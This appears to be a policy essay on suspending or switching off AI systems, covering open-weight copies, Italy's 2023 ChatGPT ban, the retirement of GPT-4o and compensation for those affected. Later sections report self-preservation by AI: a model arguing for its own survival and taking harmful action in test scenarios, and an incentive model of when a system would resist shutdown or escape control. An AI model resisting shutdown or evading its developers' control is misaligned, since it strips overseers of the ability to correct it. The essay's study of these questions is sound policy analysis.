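A criminal who uses a model to write malicious software wants to cause harm and will look for another model if that one is switched off, but casual misusers may not bother. Many of the people who asked Grok to undress a stranger probably did so because the button was in front of them, and would not have spent an hour looking for another tool. The users who keep looking are likely to be the most determined and may also be the most dangerous.

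An AI system that causes harm in pursuit of its own goals is a mixed case. Nobody wants another system to escape from its test environment, but the developer wants a more capable model and will probably train it in a similar way. The order might then remove one model while its successor has the same harmful tendency. Anthropic released version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos about five months after version 5, so a one-year suspension that named only version 5 would have had little effect by the time it ended.

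### How long a suspension stays useful

Suspending a model that no rival can match is worthwhile even if users want the harm, but only until a rival catches up. In the earlier cost-benefit test, e, the share of the danger that suspension removes, was constant. Suppose instead that a rival will match the model in four months and that e falls steadily from 1 to 0 over that time.

| Length of suspension | Average share of the danger removed |
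|---|---|
| 1 month | 88% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 12 months | 17% |

For the earlier model with a 1 in 1,000 monthly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, suspension is worth its cost only while e is above 0.3, which is a little under three months. After that, the developer's customers would still bear the cost, but most of the protection would be gone.

This assumes that nothing else changes in the meantime. If software companies spend those three months fixing the flaws that the model could exploit, both the model's return and the rival's arrival will be less dangerous, so a short suspension can prevent harm permanently. Letting defenders use Mythos before the public could use Fable followed the same logic.

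A government can also restrict all the substitutes at once, as drug squads might raid every market on the same day. This would keep e high for longer, but it would also multiply the loss to users, and the government may not be able to restrict foreign rivals. People may also get around a national restriction, as many Italians did when their country blocked ChatGPT in 2023.

### Copies that nobody can recall

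An order can stop a hosted service because every request goes through machines that the developer controls and can disconnect. But users of an open-weight model can run their copy on a computer with no internet connection, where the developer can't reach it or even know that it exists.

In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked within about a week of the company offering them to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already copied and shared the files. Users also train some copies further, compress them to run on smaller machines, or merge them with other models, and the results may not be recognisable from a list of file names.

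A government can still order websites to stop offering the weights, which does little about existing copies but makes the model harder for newcomers to find. It can also order companies that rent out computing power to stop hosting the model. That would matter most for the largest models, which few people can run at home. A criminal group with its own servers would be unaffected, so as a rule these orders inconvenience careless users more than dedicated ones. Developers should restrict a dangerous open-weight model before its release, which is when Moonshot made its cuts, because nobody can correct the mistake of releasing it unrestricted.

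A company may be unable to switch off software it has supplied, even if that software isn't open. Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies, has no switch for turning off the installations that NATO uses, according to Computerworld's *Vi kan ikke slukke for et af verdens mest avancerede militære it-systemer* (2026). Armies have good reason to want this, because otherwise a company or its home government could disable their software in a war. But if such an installation became dangerous, only the customer could stop it, so ordering the maker to do so would achieve nothing.

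Organisations can lose track of copies in their own buildings too. The watchdog Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne found that Denmark's defence intelligence service still held copies of information it had deleted a year earlier after a previous check. The service had deleted the information from the system staff used, but an error had left the copies in a separate environment for preparing new software. The watchdog found 28 such cases. AI developers also keep test versions and backups, so an order to delete a model should require them to search for these.

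### What an order should name

Even if a regulator can reach every copy, it has to decide which to stop. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an imagined householder in 2030 who lets an AI agent improve her internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell her that her home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that approved the connection.

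Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects what an AI system did to the human behind it, much as a bank has to know who owns an account. "Thick" identity separates AI systems into agents that each have stable and coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need both, because even careful humans can't supervise every decision their agents make.

To explain thick identity, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. In a second version, both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to whatever Betty does, leaving Betty free to continue for both of them. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first version and as a single agent in the second.

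Arbel and colleagues are mainly concerned with incentives, which have to target whatever has the goals, whereas incapacitation has to target whatever can do harm, which may be something else. Suppose a thousand copies of a model have unrelated tasks and goals, but a criminal can persuade any of them to write malicious software. Under Arbel and colleagues' approach, the copies might count as a thousand separate agents, but stopping one would be useless because the criminal could use another.

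Goals matter when copies cooperate. If one agent's work can pass to another with the same goal, an order has to stop both. Regulators may not know in July whether 1,200 agents are pursuing one plan or hundreds, so in an emergency it would be safer to stop them all and distinguish between them afterwards.

The right target depends on the source of the danger:

| Source of the danger | What the order should name | What could escape it |
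|---|---|---|
| One set of instructions, like Anchor's profile in the simulated town | The service that uses those instructions | The same instructions given to another model |
| A trait in the weights | Every service that runs those weights, and every model made from them | A successor trained from scratch |
| A developer's way of training | New releases by that developer, until they pass a test for the trait | Rivals that train in the same way |
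| One user | All of that user's accounts | A new account in another name |

Current laws are vague about this. Arbel and colleagues note that California's SB 53 deals with the risk that a model will evade its developer's control, but doesn't explain how to attribute the evasion when the model has millions of instances or shares its weights with other services. An order that names "the model" could leave a company unsure whether it must shut down one website or every product it sells.

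The choice of what to switch off may also affect how an AI system reacts. Many goals are easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so a capable agent may have a reason to avoid shutdown. If all copies of a model share the same goals, the system has little reason to resist the end of one conversation, because the other copies can still pursue them. It might have more reason to resist if each conversation has its own goals. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because of the risk that models will try to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues warn that this won't work if the weights are the wrong unit to preserve. A developer could test this by telling agents in a simulation that it will preserve their weights, their current task or neither, and comparing how often they resist shutdown.

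Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Each A-corp would hold its own money and computing power, and would need a digital certificate for every legally recognised action. The main aim is to give AI agents something to lose, but A-corps could also make incapacitation easier, because a regulator could freeze one A-corp's computing power without working out how many agents were inside it. This would not stop any dangerous agents running elsewhere, on a stolen account or a private server. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, so the law would have to require A-corps.

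### Evidence that a suspension reduced harm

A regulator can easily show that a suspended system stopped causing harm, but it needs to know whether total harm fell. Suppose that in a typical month criminals carry out 300 attacks with the help of AI, 100 of them using one model. A regulator suspends that model, and the next month there are 260 attacks, all using other tools. If nothing else changed, the suspension prevented 40 of the model's 100 attacks, and criminals carried out the other 60 with other tools. That makes e, the share of attacks prevented, about 0.4. A regulator that counted only the suspended model's attacks would see them fall to zero and put e at 1.

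Other things usually change while a model is suspended. Attacks may already have been falling, or publicity about the suspension may have led companies to improve their security. Researchers would therefore want a comparison, such as a kind of attack that the model could not help with. If both kinds fell equally, the suspension probably did not cause the fall. Researchers should also check whether attacks rise when the model comes back, because a fall followed by a rise would be much stronger evidence than a fall alone.

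Restoring access in stages makes it easier to measure whether switching off a model works. If a developer reopened a model to randomly chosen groups of users a week apart, researchers could compare the groups that had access with those still waiting. Anthropic restored its models in stages in June, but the government chose the first users because it trusted them, so a low rate of misuse among them would be little evidence of how the public would behave. Even with a random order, the comparison would miss some effects, since one user's attack can hurt people in any group.

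The most informative data on misuse would probably come from rival developers. If Fable's withdrawal pushed criminals towards other models, those models should have received more requests of the kind that Fable's filters used to block. Each developer could count these requests by week and give only the totals to an independent researcher. No increase would suggest that most people gave up, or that they moved to open-weight models, where nobody keeps a central record of requests. Researchers could check for a move to open-weight models by looking at downloads.

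The cases so far provide only some of this evidence. The fall in images after X's paywall is the best evidence that a restriction reduced harm, but it covers one website, and users could have moved to Grok's separate app or to other image tools. Cruise's fleet was so small, and serious injuries so rare, that removing it would not noticeably change San Francisco's accident figures. For the gravest dangers, researchers may never see enough disasters to compare. They would have to rely on attempts and near misses, and on whether the people responsible found another way.

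## Who bears the cost, and what they are owed

When a regulator switches off a popular AI system, most of the people it harms have done nothing wrong. Abbott and Sarch call this spillover, and how much it matters depends partly on how large the losses are. The best measurements come from Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for four weeks in the spring of 2023. The ban came as a surprise and other European countries kept the service, so researchers could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere.

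### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI affected ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Eleven days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an order for OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. According to CR-online's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, the authority said that OpenAI was collecting personal data unlawfully, gave people no information about it, and had no system for checking children's ages. The order covered only data processing, but OpenAI complied by blocking Italian users. Similarly, in June 2026 Anthropic responded to an order about foreign nationals by withdrawing two models from everyone.

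Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, set out the regulator's conditions for the service's return. OpenAI had until the end of the month to tell people how it used their data, name a proper legal basis for training on it, and let them object or have errors corrected. It had to make new users declare their age at once, but had until 30 September to introduce a real age-verification system. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that ChatGPT came back on 28 April.

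The legal case lasted much longer than the ban. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for using personal data without an adequate legal basis, among other violations (ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court considered only jurisdiction. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary nine months before the fine, so the case fell under Irish jurisdiction. The ruling came three years after the ban and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

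Because the danger was to privacy, the ban provides little evidence about how well a suspension prevents attacks or accidents. It does provide evidence about L, the loss to developers and users in the cost-benefit test.

### What programmers lost

Programmers are easy to study because many of them work in public on GitHub, a website that records every change to a project. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) looked at about 8,000 of them within weeks of the ban. They reported that output fell by half in the first two working days and then recovered. But they measured output by the number of developers releasing a finished version of their software, which is a rare event. The fall appeared only among people who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of activity showed no significant drop.

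A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Overall output didn't change significantly, but Italians closed fewer issues (bug reports or requests for changes). Less experienced users became slightly more productive, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT in 2023 often gave wrong answers about code, and beginners were bad at noticing them.

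Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%, with the largest losses among novices, and developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

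The longer study is the better guide to a suspension that lasts for weeks. The shorter one covers only the four days after the ban, which is too little time for project delays to show, and those were also the last working days before Easter. Neither study covers the private code that most companies write. Both also average over all developers, though some may never have used ChatGPT and others may have got around the block, as *AI and jobs* (2025) points out. If 40% of developers used it, an average fall of 6.4% would mean an average fall of 16% among users.

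The ban was easy to evade. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day of the ban. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals where a user is, rose by about 9% that week. Many employers forbid such tools on their networks, which would not have stopped a criminal, so the ban probably affected people who follow rules at work the most.

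### What investors thought

The share prices of companies that stood to gain from AI also fell. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, shares of Italian companies in the most exposed industries, such as information and professional services, did about 9% worse than those of their counterparts. Smaller and younger companies suffered more. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly, perhaps because established companies benefited when new rivals lost a cheap tool.

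The 9% fall is too large to be just the cost of a month without ChatGPT. A company's shares might be worth 15 years of its profits, so losing a month's profit would reduce their value by about 0.6%. The exposed companies' shares also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Either investors were worried about something more lasting, such as further restrictions on AI in Italy, or the fall had another cause. If the first explanation is right, a regulator can do much of the economic damage by leaving people unsure what it will do next.

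The peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on financial analysts, and its abstract doesn't mention the 9%. Analysts based in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. Nobody would have thought to claim compensation for these effects. The analysts lost some convenience, and investors who may never have used ChatGPT had worse information.

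### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

Italians had been using ChatGPT for only about four months when they lost access to it. The withdrawal of GPT-4o shows what can happen when people have had longer to become dependent on a model.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users without warning. After protests, OpenAI restored it within days for paying customers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). The share among paying customers must have been higher, since most users didn't pay and so couldn't choose the model.

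When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, users lost the same thing they would have lost in a suspension, although no regulator ordered the removal and OpenAI didn't present it as a safety measure. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, read 1,482 posts from that month under the hashtag #keep4o. About 13% described depending on the model for work, and 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice a huge blow, and others grieved for it as a friend.

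Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and used another OpenAI model to sort them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. Only 2% of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives. The people posting were the model's most devoted users, writing about ten posts each, so the percentages can't be applied to all its users. They do show that a newer model with higher scores is not always a substitute.

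Some of the dependence was itself dangerous. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) lists eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that people posting under #keep4o described the model as a substitute for a therapist. For a few users, it may have been both a threat to their health and a support they relied on. A regulator who removed it to protect them would still have to consider what happened to them once it was gone.

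### Who loses what

| Who loses | What they lose | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Revenue, and customers who don't return | Clear conditions for return |
| Deployers, such as a company that built a product on the model | Work already done, and the cost of rebuilding it | Notice, and an earlier version to fall back on |
| Ordinary users | Time, convenience and familiar ways of working | A refund and a copy of their own data |
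| People who rely on the system for health or safety | Treatment, warnings or support | A working replacement before the switch-off |

Developers chose to sell the system and can spread their losses over other products, while a deployer may have no other product. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model available to software companies through its programming interface (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). This was only a partial solution because, as Wu notes, the version matching the one in ChatGPT disappeared from the interface four days later, leaving an older one.

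Medical devices show why the last group needs separate treatment. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and be inhaled. It told people with sleep apnoea to stop using the machines and ask a doctor about alternatives, but told patients on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop until they had spoken to a doctor. Both kinds of machine contained much the same foam, but a patient who can't breathe without a ventilator is safer using a recalled one than going without. Many people with sleep apnoea then waited over a year for a replacement.

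The average loss from suspending an AI system can hide severe harm to a few people. If a suspension causes a million users to lose $10 each and one patient to die, the average loss is small. A regulator should therefore ask developers, before any emergency, which customers use a system for medical care or critical infrastructure.

### Nozick on forbidding risky activities

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed what people are owed for this kind of restriction. He imagined a man with epilepsy who might never have a seizure at the wheel. Nozick thought other people may forbid him to drive, but because they gain the safety, they must compensate him for the disadvantage, for example by helping to pay for taxis. The principle covers only ordinary activities that matter in people's lives and might harm others, so someone who enjoys playing Russian roulette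 with a gun to a stranger's head is owed nothing for being stopped.

The principle covers the man's disadvantage compared with other people's normal situation, which may be less than his whole loss. He can claim the cost of getting to work, but perhaps not compensation for the lost pleasure of driving there. Nozick also applied the principle to preventive detention. If a state wanted to confine people who had done nothing wrong, it might have to put them somewhere pleasant, such as a fenced area with hotels and recreation. Caruso and Pereboom's quarantine model includes a similar requirement.

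Applied to AI, Nozick's principle seems to favour users over developers. Writing code with an assistant is an ordinary activity, and a programmer who loses the assistant for other people's protection has a claim to compensation. Releasing a model after ignoring clear signs of danger is closer to Russian roulette. A careful developer whose product turns out to be risky is somewhere in between.

One objection is that the principle is unstable. Either the man has a right to drive, and nobody may stop him even if they compensate him, or he has no such right, and nobody owes him anything for stopping him. Nozick knew this argument and thought it hasty, with good reason. The law often lets a government take property if it pays the owner. A city can buy a house against the owner's will to build a road, even though she had every right to live there.

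It is also unclear who counts as disadvantaged. When health inspectors close a restaurant, its regular customers get no compensation, and few people think they should. A ChatGPT user is also a customer, and she is still allowed to write code without it. She differs from the diners in how much she has come to rely on the service and how easily she can replace it. A standard based on those differences would exclude most casual users but include the hospital patient, even if the patient never paid for the AI system or knew it existed.

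A more practical worry is that compensation could make developers less careful. If the state compensated every developer whose model it suspended, taxpayers would cover the loss instead of the company.

### Why makers usually pay for a recall

Product law mostly does the reverse of what Nozick proposed. In the United States, a carmaker that has to recall a car for a safety defect must repair it free of charge, replace it or refund the owner, even if the carmaker was careful. Philips paid for the replacement breathing machines and later agreed to pay at least $479 million to settle claims for users' financial losses.

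This rule gives the maker a reason to find faults before customers do. It also makes a product's price reflect its risks, since a company that expects recalls has to charge for them. But it generally doesn't require a carmaker to pay for a rental car while the owner waits for the repair, and with an AI system, most of the loss may come from being without it. A refund of one month's subscription would be worth little to a business that had built its main product on the model.

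The recall rule also burdens developers whose systems are not dangerous enough to suspend. In the imagined test of 20,000 systems, 995 of the 1,085 flagged systems fell into this group, and their developers would bear the losses from somebody else's false alarm.

In 1988, the British government began slaughtering cattle suspected of having mad cow disease. It paid farmers half the market value for an animal that proved to have the disease and full value for one that didn't. Critics worried that farmers would hide sick cows to avoid the loss, and in 1990 the government raised the payment to full value for infected animals too. Like those farmers, AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own products, so a rule that ruins any company that reports a danger will discourage reporting.

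Who should pay seems to depend on why the system was suspended. If the system really is dangerous, the developer should bear the cost, including refunds and help for customers who have to move. If an investigation shows that the danger never existed, the public should pay, because the suspension gave it some reassurance at other people's expense. Misuse by outsiders is a harder case, because the developer could have made the misuse more difficult but didn't commit it. The developer's share might therefore depend on whether its safeguards met a published standard. Under this approach, whether anyone owed Anthropic's customers money for the June 2026 suspension would depend on how serious the bypass was, and the government never published its evidence.

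### Terms for a suspension

**Notice** is the cheapest help a regulator can give, but it delays protection. Take the earlier model whose suspension prevents an expected $500 million of harm a month and costs users and developers $300 million. A week's notice gives up about $117 million of protection and preserves about $70 million of use. The net cost is $47 million, so notice is worthwhile if it saves customers more than that by reducing disruption. If criminals would rush to use the model during that week, the regulator should not give general notice, though it could still warn hospitals privately.

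Notice may also affect whether people accept a restriction. Lai found language about rights in 16 of the 31 posts that described the loss of GPT-4o as forced on users, compared with about 15% of the rest. The group is small, and anger may explain both kinds of language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that a model's behaviour can be controlled only for a limited period, before attachment to it becomes widespread. A warning at sign-up that the service might stop would cost almost nothing.

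**A time limit** makes officials repeat the cost-benefit test, so that a suspension doesn't continue just because nobody has reviewed it. Italy did this fairly well. Within two weeks it gave OpenAI a list of conditions and a deadline, and users could expect an answer by the end of April. An order could expire after 30 days unless the regulator published reasons for renewing it. Renewal should be easy when a grave danger has not been fixed.

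Review of a shutdown or restriction has to come quickly to help customers. OpenAI won its case over the fine nearly three years after Italy's ban on ChatGPT, too late to recover the working days that Italian programmers lost. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company appeal and would require it to notify users, but it would not let users appeal. Users don't need a full trial, and a reviewer could hear within days from a few large customers and a patients' group, who know things about the harm to users that neither the company nor the government does.

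**A fallback service** can reduce the loss for less money than it would take to compensate people for it. Programmers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, which may be one reason Kreitmeir and Raschky found so little disruption. If a model is suspended because it has dangerous knowledge of biology, the fallback could be an older version without that knowledge. For people attached to a chatbot, Lai suggests archives, optional access to the old model, and ways of carrying part of the relationship over to a new one. Access to the old model would be a bad idea if it was encouraging a user to harm himself, and he would need a person to talk to instead.

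**Payment** is most useful for losses that remain after these other measures. Whenever suspending every flagged system in the earlier example passes the cost-benefit test, the public gains enough, in principle, to compensate the developers of the 995 harmless ones in full. But preventing harm doesn't produce the cash to pay them. If all 20,000 developers paid into a fund, each would owe about 5% of the cost of a needless suspension, much like an insurance premium. Hospitals that lose a system should get a substitute immediately, and who pays for it can be settled later.

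### Whether the system itself can be wronged

All of this assumes that only people lose out. If an AI system has interests, switching it off could wrong it too, and some of the compensation paid to people might be owed to the system instead.

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have goals that matter morally. They didn't claim to know that any system is there yet. Several leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a computer could in principle do the same processing. Many people think death is bad for the person who dies because of the good things they miss, even if they feel nothing. A system with a future worth having could miss good things in the same way if it were switched off.

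The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, which would mean today's computers are not conscious. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of consciousness, because it learned to write from people who nearly all want to go on living. It would probably produce a moving plea against shutdown whether or not it felt anything.

Even someone who takes seriously the possibility that an AI system has interests has little reason to oppose suspending it. A suspended model has no experiences, and if its weights survive, the developer can run it again exactly as it was, so suspension is more like dreamless sleep than death. The state may quarantine people who endanger others, even though people certainly have interests. Deletion is different because nobody can undo it, so even a small chance that the system has interests could be a good reason to pay to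 store its weights.

Anthropic made such a commitment in November 2025, promising to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences it has about future models. Its reasons included that some users value a particular model, that old models are useful for research, and that models may have interests. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its own retirement but asked for more support for users who had grown attached to it.

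Promising to preserve a model's weights is sensible and costs little, but the company may be unable to keep the promise if it goes bankrupt or a court orders it to delete them. Someone could also steal a stored copy of a dangerous model, so the duty to preserve the weights has to include a duty to guard them.

### Why a system might resist

Anthropic's further reason was that its Claude Opus 4 model, in invented test scenarios, argued for its own survival when it faced replacement and sometimes took harmful action. Any model with a goal it can't achieve while switched off can pose this problem, even if it has no feelings.

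In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein develop this into a theory of conflict between people and future systems that can match or outperform them at most tasks and carry out long plans. Suppose such a system has a goal that people don't share. People will want to turn it off or reprogram it because it uses resources for nothing they value, so the system has a reason to resist. People can foresee this, which gives them a stronger reason to act first, and the system can foresee that too. Both would do better by leaving each other alone, but neither can trust the other to do so, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

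Threatening to punish a system achieves nothing if it already expects people to switch it off however it behaves. A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, because the system would know that people could violate that right whenever it suited them. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. A system that could trade its work for computing power would keep gaining from peace, and would lose all those gains if it attacked.

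This might work for a system that wants something people can sell. But owning property would also give the system power, and one with its own money and computers would be much harder to incapacitate. The solution could therefore make conflict less likely but increase the damage if people lost. It also doesn't protect against a system that is dangerous because criminals misuse it or because it makes mistakes.

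Their analysis of incentives is useful even without the new rights. Suppose a system expects to return in time to pursue its goal with probability q if it accepts suspension. If it resists, it expects to escape with probability s, and its developer deletes it if it fails. It has reason to resist whenever s is greater than q. Routine deletion makes q zero, so any chance of escape gives the system reason to resist. A suspension with published conditions and a real prospect of return raises q, and good security lowers s.

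Preserving the weights raises q less than it might seem. If the developer intends to retrain the system before restarting it, the system will come back with different goals, and the old goal will be as lost as if the developer had deleted everything. The developer should still retrain a system whose goal is what makes it dangerous. No honest promise could make such a system willing to stop, so the developer has to rely on security.

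### Signs that the wrong people are paying

The Italian studies suggest that a block could burden people who were never a threat, if employees and small companies obey it while the people the regulator wants to stop can buy a VPN. Researchers could test this by comparing how far use fell among ordinary customers and among accounts where the developer had previously found misuse. A fall of 90% among ordinary customers and 20% among the misused accounts would be a strong reason to change the measure.

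The effect on competition also needs checking. If small companies' sales fall during a suspension while their larger rivals' sales rise, the suspension is transferring money to companies that did nothing to earn it. Sales figures would be better evidence of this than share prices, which reflect both losses during the suspension and investors' fears about the next ten years.

For people who rely on a system for their health, the most important numbers are missed diagnoses, emergency admissions and deaths. Hospitals that lost a suspended model could compare these numbers with those of similar hospitals that used a different model. For GPT-4o, researchers could check whether emergency care among its heaviest users rose or fell in the weeks after it was withdrawn on 13 February 2026. A rise would mean that two weeks' notice was not enough, while a fall would mean that the withdrawal protected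 some of the people who complained most loudly about it.

Developers can check the claim about resistance with the simulated shutdowns suggested earlier, though it is much harder to find out whether a system has been wronged. If agents resist just as often when they expect their weights to survive, preserving weights does not improve safety. The case for preserving them would then rest on research, the needs of users and whatever chance there is that the model has interests of its own.
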